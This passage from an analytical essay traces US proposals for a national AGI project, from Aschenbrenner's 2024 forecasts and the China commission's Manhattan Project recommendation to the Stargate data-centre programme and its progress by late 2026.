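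Some of what Aschenbrenner wrote is plainly advice. He wanted the Senate to confirm the people in charge, and American data centres to run on natural gas if climate commitments would otherwise delay them. He also proposed offering other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) says he called for the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That overstates it, since Aschenbrenner's preferred version kept private companies as contractors, although few could have refused to join.

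His reasons for a project were mostly about security and control. He doubted that any private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, reported his warning that the Chinese Communist Party would get hold of crucial American AGI discoveries within one to two years. His case for treating China as a rival therefore depended more on theft than on China's own research, and he described a large Chinese AGI programme as likely in the future rather than already under way. He also thought it reckless to leave a chief executive in command of such a powerful weapon. He feared that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous stage, whereas a government could give up part of the American lead to make the systems safer.

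He gave much less reason to think that a project would bring AGI sooner. On his timetable, the project would start in 2027 or 2028, when private companies would already have AGI or be very close to it. He thought AGI would probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less, which he expected companies to pay for out of their growing revenue. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he suggested that a national consortium might be needed for the cluster after that, which would use more than 20% of American electricity production. He was also not confident that officials would run the project well, and he called its competence perhaps the most important open question.

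### His predictions by late 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts for computing and spending have held up well. He expected the largest training cluster of about 2026 to draw 1 gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. He also expected worldwide AI investment to be about $500 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that year that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone planned about $725 billion in capital spending. Some of that money will go to things other than AI, but his figure was, if anything, too low.

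He was too optimistic about revenue. OpenAI's revenue had doubled in six months to a yearly rate of $2 billion by February 2024, and he extended that trend to predict that a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Anthropic, which sells little except AI, had only passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted by Reuters.

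On capability, he correctly identified thinking time as the next big source of progress. Three months after the essay, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He also expected models to solve GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two. The best model scored about 60% when he wrote, while people with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80%. OpenAI reported about 88% for its o3 model that December. METR has not yet measured a model that can work alone for weeks, as he expected of his remote worker. In early 2026, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours.

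None of this shows whether effective compute is growing as fast as he said. Outsiders can't fully check his forecast of 5 orders of magnitude, on which the year 2027 depends, because a large cluster shows only what a company could train, and the companies still keep their algorithmic gains secret. Nor can outsiders fully check his warning about leaks to China, since successful spies keep their thefts secret.

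Dubach counted eight of Aschenbrenner's technical and infrastructure predictions as correct by May 2026, including more thinking time for models and a shortage of electrical power. Eight others counted as failures, including a merger of the laboratories, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. The technical and infrastructure predictions have done better, but it's too early to count the merger and the funding as failures, because Aschenbrenner expected the government project in 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories were still separate companies in October 2026, when his forecast had more than a year left to run.

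*A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which its author wrote partly with AI, lists only one clearly wrong prediction, his expectation that openly available models would fall far behind. That error weakens his case for a government project more than the revenue forecast does. If anyone can download a model close to the best, securing the leading laboratories protects a smaller advantage than he supposed.

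### The draft executive order of July 2024

Six weeks after the essay appeared, The Washington Post reported in *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) that allies of Donald Trump, who was then running for a second term, were drafting an executive order on AI. The order would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and require an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". The Benton Institute's summary, *Trump allies draft AI order to launch 'Manhattan Projects' for defense*, adds that "industry-led" agencies would evaluate AI models and secure systems against foreign adversaries. One section was titled "Make America First in AI".

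None of these proposals mentioned AGI or gave an expected date for it. The draft also called for a series of military projects, which could produce useful drones or targeting software whether or not AGI ever arrived, whereas Aschenbrenner imagined a single project working towards a single machine. In that respect the draft was closer to DARPA's plan of 1983.

According to the Post, Trump's allies wrote the draft order, which didn't commit him to anything. It would have had the government spend more on military AI while regulating the companies less, two aims that were in tension. The Post judged that the deregulation would favour Silicon Valley investors, who were increasingly supporting Trump at the time. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted the government to vet the companies' researchers, restrict their movements and guard their data centres.

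## The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI, November 2024

On November 19, 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to start a national AGI project in the first recommendation of its annual report. The recommendation gave no date for AGI, and the commissioner who had proposed it later defended it with an argument that did not depend on when AGI would arrive.

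Congress created the commission in October 2000. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Michael Kuiken recalls that lawmakers were then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations with it. They approved both but wanted somebody to monitor China and the executive branch. The party leaders in the House and Senate appoint the commission's 12 members, who can advise Congress but cannot spend money or make rules. In 2024 the members included Kuiken, who had worked in the Senate for almost 23 years, Randall Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defense, and Leland Miller, whose firm sells data on the Chinese economy.

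The commissioners heard 59 expert witnesses that year and made 32 recommendations, according to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). They put AGI first among the ten they considered most important, ahead of proposals to end duty-free entry for small packages and to repeal China's normal trade status. All 12 members voted for the report, but a single vote on all 32 recommendations doesn't show how sure each member was about AGI.

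### A definition with two thresholds

The commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added in the same sentence that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

A system that matched ordinary people at everything would meet the first half of this definition but not the second, because it would not surpass the sharpest minds at anything. The first half is close to the standard in *A Definition of AGI*, which is a well-educated adult. The second half is even stricter than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, which requires a system only to equal the most competent humans, and is close to what other writers call superintelligence.

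The difference would matter as soon as the project had results. Suppose that in 2029 a contractor delivers a system that programs, drafts contracts and keeps accounts as well as a competent professional, but cannot match the best mathematicians. The United States would have won the race under the first half of the definition and could stop. Under the second half, it would still have years of work ahead, and a Chinese system of the same quality would not count as a defeat.

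The wording also varies between versions. In the commission's web list, USCC's *Recommendations*, AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, which looks like a slip for "surpass". MeriTalk quoted "usurp" when the report came out.

### Contracts and priority orders

The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and "broad multiyear contracting authority" for deals with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Federal agencies usually receive their money a year at a time. A multiyear contract lets an agency commit to buying for several years, normally no more than five, and promise the supplier compensation if Congress later stops the funding. A company that builds data centres would value this, because construction takes years and lenders want assurance that the customer will still be there when it is finished. The recommendation included no budget.

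In February 2025 Kuiken told Axios the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He said the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also been contracts with industry, which is largely right, as DuPont's work at Hanford shows. But the government kept what DuPont made there, while AI companies own their models. The commission left open whether the government would own the AGI it paid for or just be an early customer.

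The commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Orders for approved defence programmes are rated either DO or DX. A supplier must fill DO-rated orders before ordinary commercial ones, and DX-rated orders before both. It must also put the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs, so the priority applies down the supply chain. The Pentagon keeps the DX rating for a small number of programmes. In 2007, when roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq, it gave one to mine-resistant trucks.

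A company building a data centre for an AGI project under a government contract might need large transformers from a manufacturer with a two-year waiting list. A DX rating would move the data centre to the front of the list, and an electric utility that placed its order last year would have to wait longer. The rating would not increase the number of transformers in the country, so the project would gain time by delaying other buyers, which might include other AI companies.

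The rating would also do little about some of the worst shortages. It binds suppliers in the United States, but TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and South Korean firms make much of the memory used with them. The US government could make Nvidia deliver to the project first, but it could not make TSMC produce more. The rating also helps less the more widely the Pentagon grants it, because when two DX orders conflict, the supplier has to go by their delivery dates. An "ecosystem" could involve many such orders, since it might include chips, cables, cooling equipment and gas turbines for every company in the programme.

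### A race without a date

The recommendation does not estimate when AGI will arrive, and it cites no testimony or research on the question. It also does not mention the hearing on emerging technologies that the commission had held that year. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the commission's 793-page report on the day it came out and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages that recommended the project.

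Even so, the measures the commission chose imply that AGI is fairly near. A priority rating brings a delivery forward by months or perhaps a couple of years, which would hardly matter if AGI were thirty years away. A multiyear contract usually covers five years at most. The commissioners were therefore probably assuming that AGI would arrive within the next decade. Because nobody stated that assumption, members of Congress couldn't check it, whereas readers of Aschenbrenner's forecast could find the weak steps in his reasoning.

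The commissioners also assumed that China was racing to build AGI and that winning the race would bring a large advantage. They did not explain why companies already spending heavily on AI would need federal contracts to reach AGI first.

### Kuiken's argument from surprise

Kuiken gave Axios his reason for acting without a forecast. When he proposed the idea, he told his fellow commissioners that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China was and how quickly it was moving. He said they should not rely on the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought, so the country needed to act with some decisiveness and start the project.

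He was answering a question about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had just alarmed American investors and officials. But he said he had made the argument while the commission was still preparing its report, so he saw R1 as confirmation.

Intelligence agencies sometimes miss a rival's progress. On September 20, 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, although the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. A large project takes years to organise, so a government that waits for proof that its rival is close may act too late. If the stakes are as high as Kuiken believed, a moderate chance of surprise is a good reason to prepare.

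But surprise about China can replace only one of the missing forecasts, the one about how far China has got. It doesn't show how much work remains before anyone can build AGI. If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, a Chinese laboratory could be well ahead of where every intelligence estimate puts it and still be decades from building AGI.

Evidence that China is behind also cannot count against Kuiken's argument, because China might always be hiding something. Leslie Groves reasoned similarly about the German bomb when he declined to rely on the British finding that there wasn't one. Kuiken's argument would equally support a crash programme in any other technology where China might make an unexpected advance, and a year later the commission applied it to quantum computers.

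The argument is best understood as a case for insurance. Whether insurance is worth buying depends on how likely the loss is, how bad it would be and what the premium costs, and the commission estimated none of these. Unlike ordinary insurance, an American programme could also make the loss more likely, because its declared purpose of "racing" would give Chinese leaders a reason to start a programme of their own, if they did not have one already. The risk is serious if Katzke and Futerman are right that governments would race only in response to each other.

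The same worry that the agencies might miss Chinese progress could also lead to a cheaper policy, in which Congress funds them to monitor China more closely. The commission proposed something similar in its tenth key recommendation, asking for a classified review of whether the agencies could still spot Chinese preparations for war now that China was publishing less. But the list of things to watch covered fuel stocks, factories and mobilisation plans, and did not include AI.

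Axios also asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way, but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He left the question of whether anyone could control AGI for later conversations.

### Lovely's critique

Lovely objected mainly to the claim that China was trying to build AGI. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the software company Palantir, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found nothing in the report to support this. Helberg had not replied to Lovely's request for comment by the time of publication. Lovely argued that the commission had shown that the Chinese government wanted to lead the world in AI, but that a country can want a large and profitable AI industry without trying to build AGI.

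Lovely gave the example of China's 2017 national AI plan, which is usually cited as evidence that China means to lead in AI by 2030. The plan set a 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry, which Lovely put at about $190 billion in current dollars. A commercial forecast put the Chinese market at $155 billion by 2030 and the American market at $224 billion. If the planners had expected machines that could do all human work, they would presumably have set a much higher target. Lovely said the report should have included strong evidence for a claim as serious as China racing to build AGI, though he did not claim to know that it wasn't.

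Lovely also listed mistakes by the commission's staff. They wrote several times about "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and confused ChatGPT with the models that run it. They called OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company, and wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. He counted the two-sided definition of AGI among these mistakes and thought it the most telling, because readers could see it without technical knowledge.

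A reader who agreed that the debate was important replied that the technical errors were beside the point, because someone can get product names wrong and still understand that AGI would be an enormous event, and the many experts who expected it soon might be right. The reader also thought that a Chinese plan from 2017 was no guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, since almost everyone had changed their minds about AI in between. But the reader doubted that China was racing yet, and feared that a hostile American programme might make it start. Lovely answered that a congressional commission should have had someone check the draft, and that its failure to find evidence of a Chinese race was fairly good evidence that there wasn't one.

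Most of the errors, such as the one about GPT-3.5, have no bearing on whether AGI is near. They matter because the commission gave no evidence for its recommendation. Congress had to rely on the commissioners' authority, and the errors are a reason to doubt that they had much authority on this subject. The confused definition would have mattered even if the commission had given evidence, because it describes what Congress was being asked to fund.

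Lovely's last claim goes too far. The lack of evidence in the report would matter only if the commission had looked for it, and a report that hardly mentions AGI gives little sign that it did. The commissioners also received classified briefings and can put findings in a classified annex, so there may be evidence the public cannot see. Lovely's narrower point holds up better. Helberg made the claim to a news agency, which printed it without a challenge, and he offered nothing the public could check. The 2017 plan, as the reader said, is too old to settle the matter.

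### The missile gap

Lovely saw a precedent in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when defence officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead of the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and Lovely credited it with helping him win and with justifying a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens.

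The missile gap is only a partial precedent for the AGI case. It began with a genuine surprise, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which proved that the Soviets could build powerful rockets. Analysts then overestimated how many missiles Soviet factories would produce, but later evidence could correct their forecast. American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The commission's claim about AGI included no number that evidence could correct in this way.

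This history counts against Kuiken's advice, because the country that waited for better intelligence would have learned within a few years that it was ahead. The Soviet bomb of 1949 supports the advice. The difference may be that missile bases are large and stand in the open, while a laboratory close to a working bomb looks much like one that isn't. AI falls somewhere in between. Satellites can find a big data centre, and Chinese companies publish many of their models, but a new training method leaves no trace until somebody releases a product that uses it.

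### What Congress did

Two years later, Congress had not set up the programme. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* describes the commission as generally hardline on China and says that Congress and the administration often take no action on its proposals. In early 2025, according to Axios, Congress was busy with the budget bill while commissioners took the report to lawmakers and officials.

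Congress did act on some of the commission's other 2024 recommendations. In 2025 it voted to end duty-free entry for small commercial packages from 2027, and in the defence act for fiscal 2026 it restricted American investment in Chinese technology. Both measures regulated existing activity at little cost to the budget, whereas the AGI programme would have required a great deal of money for something that nobody had defined clearly.

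The same defence act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, also required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee was to analyse where advanced AI was heading, including towards AGI, and to draft a policy for adopting it and managing its risks. This is far short of a Manhattan Project, since the committee does not buy chips or give any company priority. But its first task is to look ahead at the technology, which the commission had left out.

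### "Quantum First" by 2030

In its next annual report, in November 2025, the commission called for a race in a different technology, quantum computing. It asked Congress to adopt "Quantum First" by 2030 as a national goal, with the aim of giving the United States a computing advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science (USCC, *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations*, 2025). Quantum computers use the physics of very small things to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. A large enough one could break the public-key encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages. The commission proposed significant funding, new laboratories and an institute for quantum software. Quantum technology had also been on the 2024 list, but among the lesser recommendations.

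This time the commissioners wrote Kuiken's argument into the text. "For the purposes of this recommendation", they presumed that China was actively racing to build a quantum computer that could break codes and was likely concealing the location and progress of its most advanced work. Unlike in 2024, the text made clear that this was a presumption. The commissioners thought that being first could have "irreversible strategic consequences".

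The goal is also easier to test than AGI, because a quantum computer either can or cannot break a given code, and engineers can estimate how large a machine that would take. The commission set 2030 as a target but did not estimate when China would have such a machine. It called the timeline "essential" for reaching the goal before any adversary, which would be true only if the adversary needed longer than that.

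The commission's top recommendation in 2025 was a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions, as Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported. On AI, the commissioners focused on chips. They wanted American companies to rent the most powerful exportable chips to Chinese customers through the cloud instead of selling them, so that Washington could see who was using them and cut off users who shouldn't have access. This would help the United States stay ahead by slowing China down, and would be useful whether AGI is near or far.

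The items on biotechnology, chips, quantum computing and manufacturing do not mention AGI. Item 8 is classified, and the public list describes it only as relating to "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". The commissioners may have pursued the AGI project in that item, where outsiders cannot judge their reasons.

### The recommendations of November 2026

The commission published its next report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, on November 18, 2026, with Schriver as chair and Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI programme, as vice chair. One of the report's ten chapters covers China's bid to control every layer of AI technology "from Wafer to Weights", meaning from the silicon to the finished model.

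The commission made 30 recommendations, two more than the year before. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. A second call for a Manhattan Project would be an odd omission from an article whose headline is about AI, chips and data security, though a summary can leave things out.

According to Radio Free Asia, the commissioners wanted independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, before Americans used them in critical infrastructure, national security work or with sensitive personal data. Permission would expire after a set time. They also wanted any company that exports advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sale would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed, including capacity for memory and chip packaging.

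These proposals assume that China is a serious competitor in AI, but they make no claim about a race to AGI. *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the commission still found a significant gap in computing power, mainly because of American export controls. A country that believes it has such a lead has good reason to protect it, and somewhat less reason to start a crash programme for fear that it has already fallen behind.

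*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties in Congress for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill. The Democrats had just won both chambers in elections in which many voters were worried about AI and data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports emerging support in both parties for a range of new rules, and one of the ideas under discussion was a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban might well cover the AGI that the commission had asked Congress to build, going by the second half of the commission's definition.

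## Stargate and the claim that AGI was close, from January 2025

On January 21, 2025, two months after the commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project, President Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate at the White House. It was his first full day back in office. He introduced Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle, who announced that Stargate, a new company, would build data centres in the United States for OpenAI. The $500 billion plan did not need a vote in Congress. Son told reporters that AGI was coming "very, very soon".

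### What the companies and the government offered

According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project*, the new company would start deploying $100 billion immediately and intended to invest $500 billion over four years. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners.

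In the official transcript, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Son said that he had promised in December to invest $100 billion, that Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and that he was now back with $500 billion. Trump said a few minutes later that the $500 billion came on top of the earlier pledge, so the two men may have been counting differently. Neither linked the sum to an estimate of what AGI would cost.

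Spread over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, which is close to the share of the economy that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. Trump offered no federal money, only the lighter kind of government help that a national project can involve. He said he would help "through emergency declarations" and make it easy for the companies to build power plants next to their data centres. He also said he wouldn't cancel President Biden's order opening federal land to data centres.

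Ellison told Trump that the project would be "simply impossible" without him and said that ten buildings were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. Work there had started under Biden. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, the site's developer, applied for a permit for a 360-megawatt gas power plant five months before the announcement and received it within six days. Crusoe ordered its first ten turbines in December 2024.

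Federal help could matter more for the later sites. In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, the wait for a grid connection had grown from two years to as much as seven. On-site power plants avoid that wait, but the most efficient gas turbines also took up to seven years to get, so Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines instead.

### The dates that Son and Altman gave

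Both men had been making forecasts for some time, with different meanings of AGI:

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | What he meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Son | AGI within ten years | Ten times as intelligent as all people put together |
| June 2024 | Son | AGI by 2030, superintelligence by 2035 | One to ten times as smart as a person, then 10,000 times |
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Not defined |
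| November 2024 | Altman | "AGI", when asked what excited him about 2025 | Not defined |
| Early January 2025 | Altman | AGI "probably" during Trump's term | AI that can do what very skilled people in important jobs can do |
| January 21, 2025 | Son | AGI "very, very soon", then superintelligence | Not defined |
| February 2025 | Son | AGI sooner than the two to three years he had given the previous autumn | Not defined |

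In sixteen months, Son's date for AGI moved from 2033 to 2027 at the latest, partly because he changed what he meant by the term. In 2023 he meant a machine ten times as intelligent as all of humanity, but by the following summer he meant something like a human genius. His date for the far more powerful system barely moved. In June 2025 he told shareholders that he wanted SoftBank to be the leading platform for superintelligence within ten years, which again points to 2035. The change in definition would therefore have partly misled anyone who took "very, very soon" to mean that the technology had sped up.

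Altman's statements are harder to reconcile. Two thousand days after his September 2024 essay is March 2030, and four thousand days after it is September 2035. His answer about 2025, in an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, may have been a joke, since he added that he was also excited about having a child, but many people took it as a forecast. In December 2024 he told a New York Times conference that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and matter much less. Despite the early date, this weakens the case for a national project, because a government has little reason to race for AGI if it will change little.

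Altman's forecast about the presidential term, made in an interview with Bloomberg Businessweek, is the clearest because it gives a deadline of January 2029 and a rough definition of AGI. In the same interview he called AGI a sloppy term. OpenAI's charter defines it more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could match skilled people in a dozen important jobs without meeting that definition. The Information had also reported that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. OpenAI was losing money, so by that measure AGI within four years was close to impossible. In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term.

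Axios had reported that Altman would brief officials in Washington on January 30, and rumours were spreading online that OpenAI had made a breakthrough. The day before the Stargate event, Altman wrote on X that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month, and he asked his followers to "cut your expectations 100x". This is technically consistent with his forecast to Bloomberg, since AGI could still arrive by 2028. It fits less well with Son's remark, which Altman did not correct while standing beside him. In his own remarks at the event, Altman said he was glad "for AGI to get built here" and gave no date.

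The written announcement was more cautious than either of them. It mentions AGI once, near the end, as something the partners look forward to building for everyone's benefit. Most of it is about American leadership in AI, jobs, rebuilding industry and "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". The quotation is from the copy on SoftBank's website, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025).

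Trump did not use the term AGI. He talked about jobs, electricity and keeping the technology in the country, and said that China and others were competitors. He asked what AI would do for medicine, and Ellison described blood tests that find cancer early and vaccines designed for each patient. Trump saw the emergency as a shortage of electricity and buildings, a view that did not depend on when, or whether, he expected AGI.

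### The first week's doubts

That evening, Elon Musk wrote on X that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit the site in Texas. Musk was advising Trump, but he also ran xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, so he had a commercial reason to belittle the project. His point was still fair, because the company said it "intends to invest" money it would mostly have to borrow.

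Fortune (2025) called Stargate arguably the technology industry's biggest gamble ever. It objected that the investment had no guaranteed return, that nobody knew how to make money from AI on such a scale, and that there was no agreed definition of the AGI it was supposed to help create. Just Security questioned whether there was enough demand and whether the administration could overcome local resistance to data centres.

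Six days after the announcement, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors had noticed that DeepSeek's R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model and had apparently cost much less to train. The argument was that if good models were going to be cheap, nobody would need $500 billion of data centres. The usual answer was that people would use a cheaper product more, and that a laboratory with a better method could still get more out of it with more chips. The second point is Aschenbrenner's reasoning about effective compute. Demand for chips kept growing, and the large technology companies raised their spending sharply over the next two years.

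### Federal land and the end of 2027

Trump said he would keep the order, which Biden had signed a week earlier, on January 14. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) required the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each where companies could lease land for a "frontier AI data center", one able to develop models that roughly match or surpass the best of their time.

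The schedule was fast for a federal programme. The departments were to list their sites by the end of February 2025, invite bids by the end of March and choose winners by the end of June. The leases would set a target of starting construction by January 1, 2026, and running at full capacity by December 31, 2027.

Companies would pay for everything, including the environmental reviews, the power lines and a market rent for the land, and they would own the buildings. In return for the land and quicker permits, they would have to arrange enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, follow federal security standards, and sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to research and test models for national security risks. They would also have to offer the government access to their models for national security work at market rates or better.

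Biden's stated reason for hurrying was that competitors were "already" racing to lead in developing and adopting AI, so the United States needed the infrastructure on a "time frame" that would keep it ahead. This is a version of the rival premise, but it doesn't explain why the deadline was 2027. The order's statement of purpose doesn't mention AGI.

Some people around Biden did have an arrival date in mind. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, told New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems in the next couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit. If officials shared this view, a target of 2027 makes sense, because a data centre that opened in 2032 would be too late to affect who built such systems first. But they left this reasoning out of the order.

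In April 2025 Trump's Energy Department named 16 possible AI sites, most of them laboratories or former nuclear weapons plants. *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* keeps the earlier target of starting operation by the end of 2027. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, introduced the list by calling the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project", according to World Nuclear News' *US national labs identified as potential AI sites*. The list included Oak Ridge, where the original project enriched its uranium, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which DuPont built for the hydrogen bomb.

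In July 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order after all and replaced it with the *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It told the Commerce Department to offer large data centre projects financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy the output. The new order dropped Biden's rule that companies bear every cost, as well as his conditions about clean power and model testing.

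The department has fallen well behind its target:

- *Savannah River.* In July 2026 the department's nuclear security agency chose the engineering contractor Amentum for a 1-gigawatt data centre. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* makes clear that this only began negotiations for a lease.
- *Paducah, Kentucky.* The department announced in the same month that the investment firm Brookfield would develop a $100 billion, 1.8-gigawatt campus at a former uranium plant. According to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026), construction should finish in 2031, and Brookfield was still talking to possible customers.
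- *Oak Ridge, Tennessee.* The department invited proposals for two sites and then stopped accepting them, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* in August 2026. It had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio.
- *Portsmouth, Ohio.* SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building a 10-gigawatt campus partly on the site of another uranium plant. It should have its first 800 megawatts in 2028.

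The end-of-2027 target for these sites seems to have been a way of making agencies hurry. If the United States had needed the sites by then to win the AI race, the programme would already have failed, and nobody in the administration has said that it has. Wright still describes each new campus, including one that will take until 2031, as a way to "ensure the United States wins the AI race".

### Stargate in late 2026

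The land programme and Stargate overlap at the Ohio campus, which the Energy Department announced in March 2026 as part of a trade agreement with Japan. WTOP News' *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) puts the Japanese funding for the gas power plants at $33.3 billion. The administration thus helped raise Japanese money for a site that OpenAI would use.

In August OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for the campus. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports that construction will run through 2032. SB Energy will own and operate the site, and Nvidia will supply the chips for at least the first half.

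Several other sites are under way. Oracle owns the chips at a campus in New Mexico. In *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, Epoch AI expects the campus to hold the equivalent of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in the last quarter of 2028, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably had combined at the end of 2025. The first two buildings in Abilene, with about 200 megawatts, opened in September 2025.

OpenAI has also changed its plans often. It turned down an expansion at Abilene, paused a project in Britain because energy was too expensive, and dropped one in Norway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. The French trade publication LeMagIT, citing The Information, reported in *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter* that OpenAI and Oracle had given up all of Abilene except the two finished buildings. The Decoder's version is more likely,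 since the buildings already running there served OpenAI. LeMagIT also reported that OpenAI's constant changes exasperated Crusoe, and that OpenAI blamed Crusoe for letting winter weather damage the liquid cooling.

Despite this, OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had already met its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, but it was counting contracted capacity. It had signed for 3 of the 10 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, including 2 from Amazon, and hardly any company can build that quickly. According to LeMagIT, all the servers running OpenAI's services drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Cleanview argues that Stargate sites are taking longer and costing more than competitors' sites. Its author's firm has a commercial interest because it sells a report on the subject, but the schedules in Ohio and New Mexico do show how long the largest campuses take to build.

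No public running total shows how much of the $500 billion the partners have spent. It would be hard to calculate, because Stargate has turned out to be a name for many deals more than a single company. SB Energy owns one campus, Oracle owns the chips in another, and OpenAI rents capacity from Amazon and Microsoft.

OpenAI's planned spending on computing power has fallen and then risen. In November 2025 Altman wrote that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, according to CNBC, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. The planned total later reportedly grew to $856 billion, about 43% more, though the two figures may not cover the same years or costs. Radar Digital, a small outlet, reports in *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) that OpenAI was considering another revision after the November elections,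 in which candidates who wanted to restrict data centres did well.

### Whether the investment needs AGI to come early

The written announcement called Stargate "critical" on the path to AGI. If that is right, AGI can't arrive much before the data centres do, and the largest of them will not open until 2028 or later. "Very, very soon" would then have to mean about four years. Alternatively, OpenAI could build AGI on the computers it already has or is about to get, and use Stargate to run it for customers. The Ohio campus's schedule fits this second reading better, because little more than the first 800 megawatts of its planned 10 gigawatts will be working by the end of Trump's term, the date by which Altman forecast AGI. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 also comes before most of this capacity.

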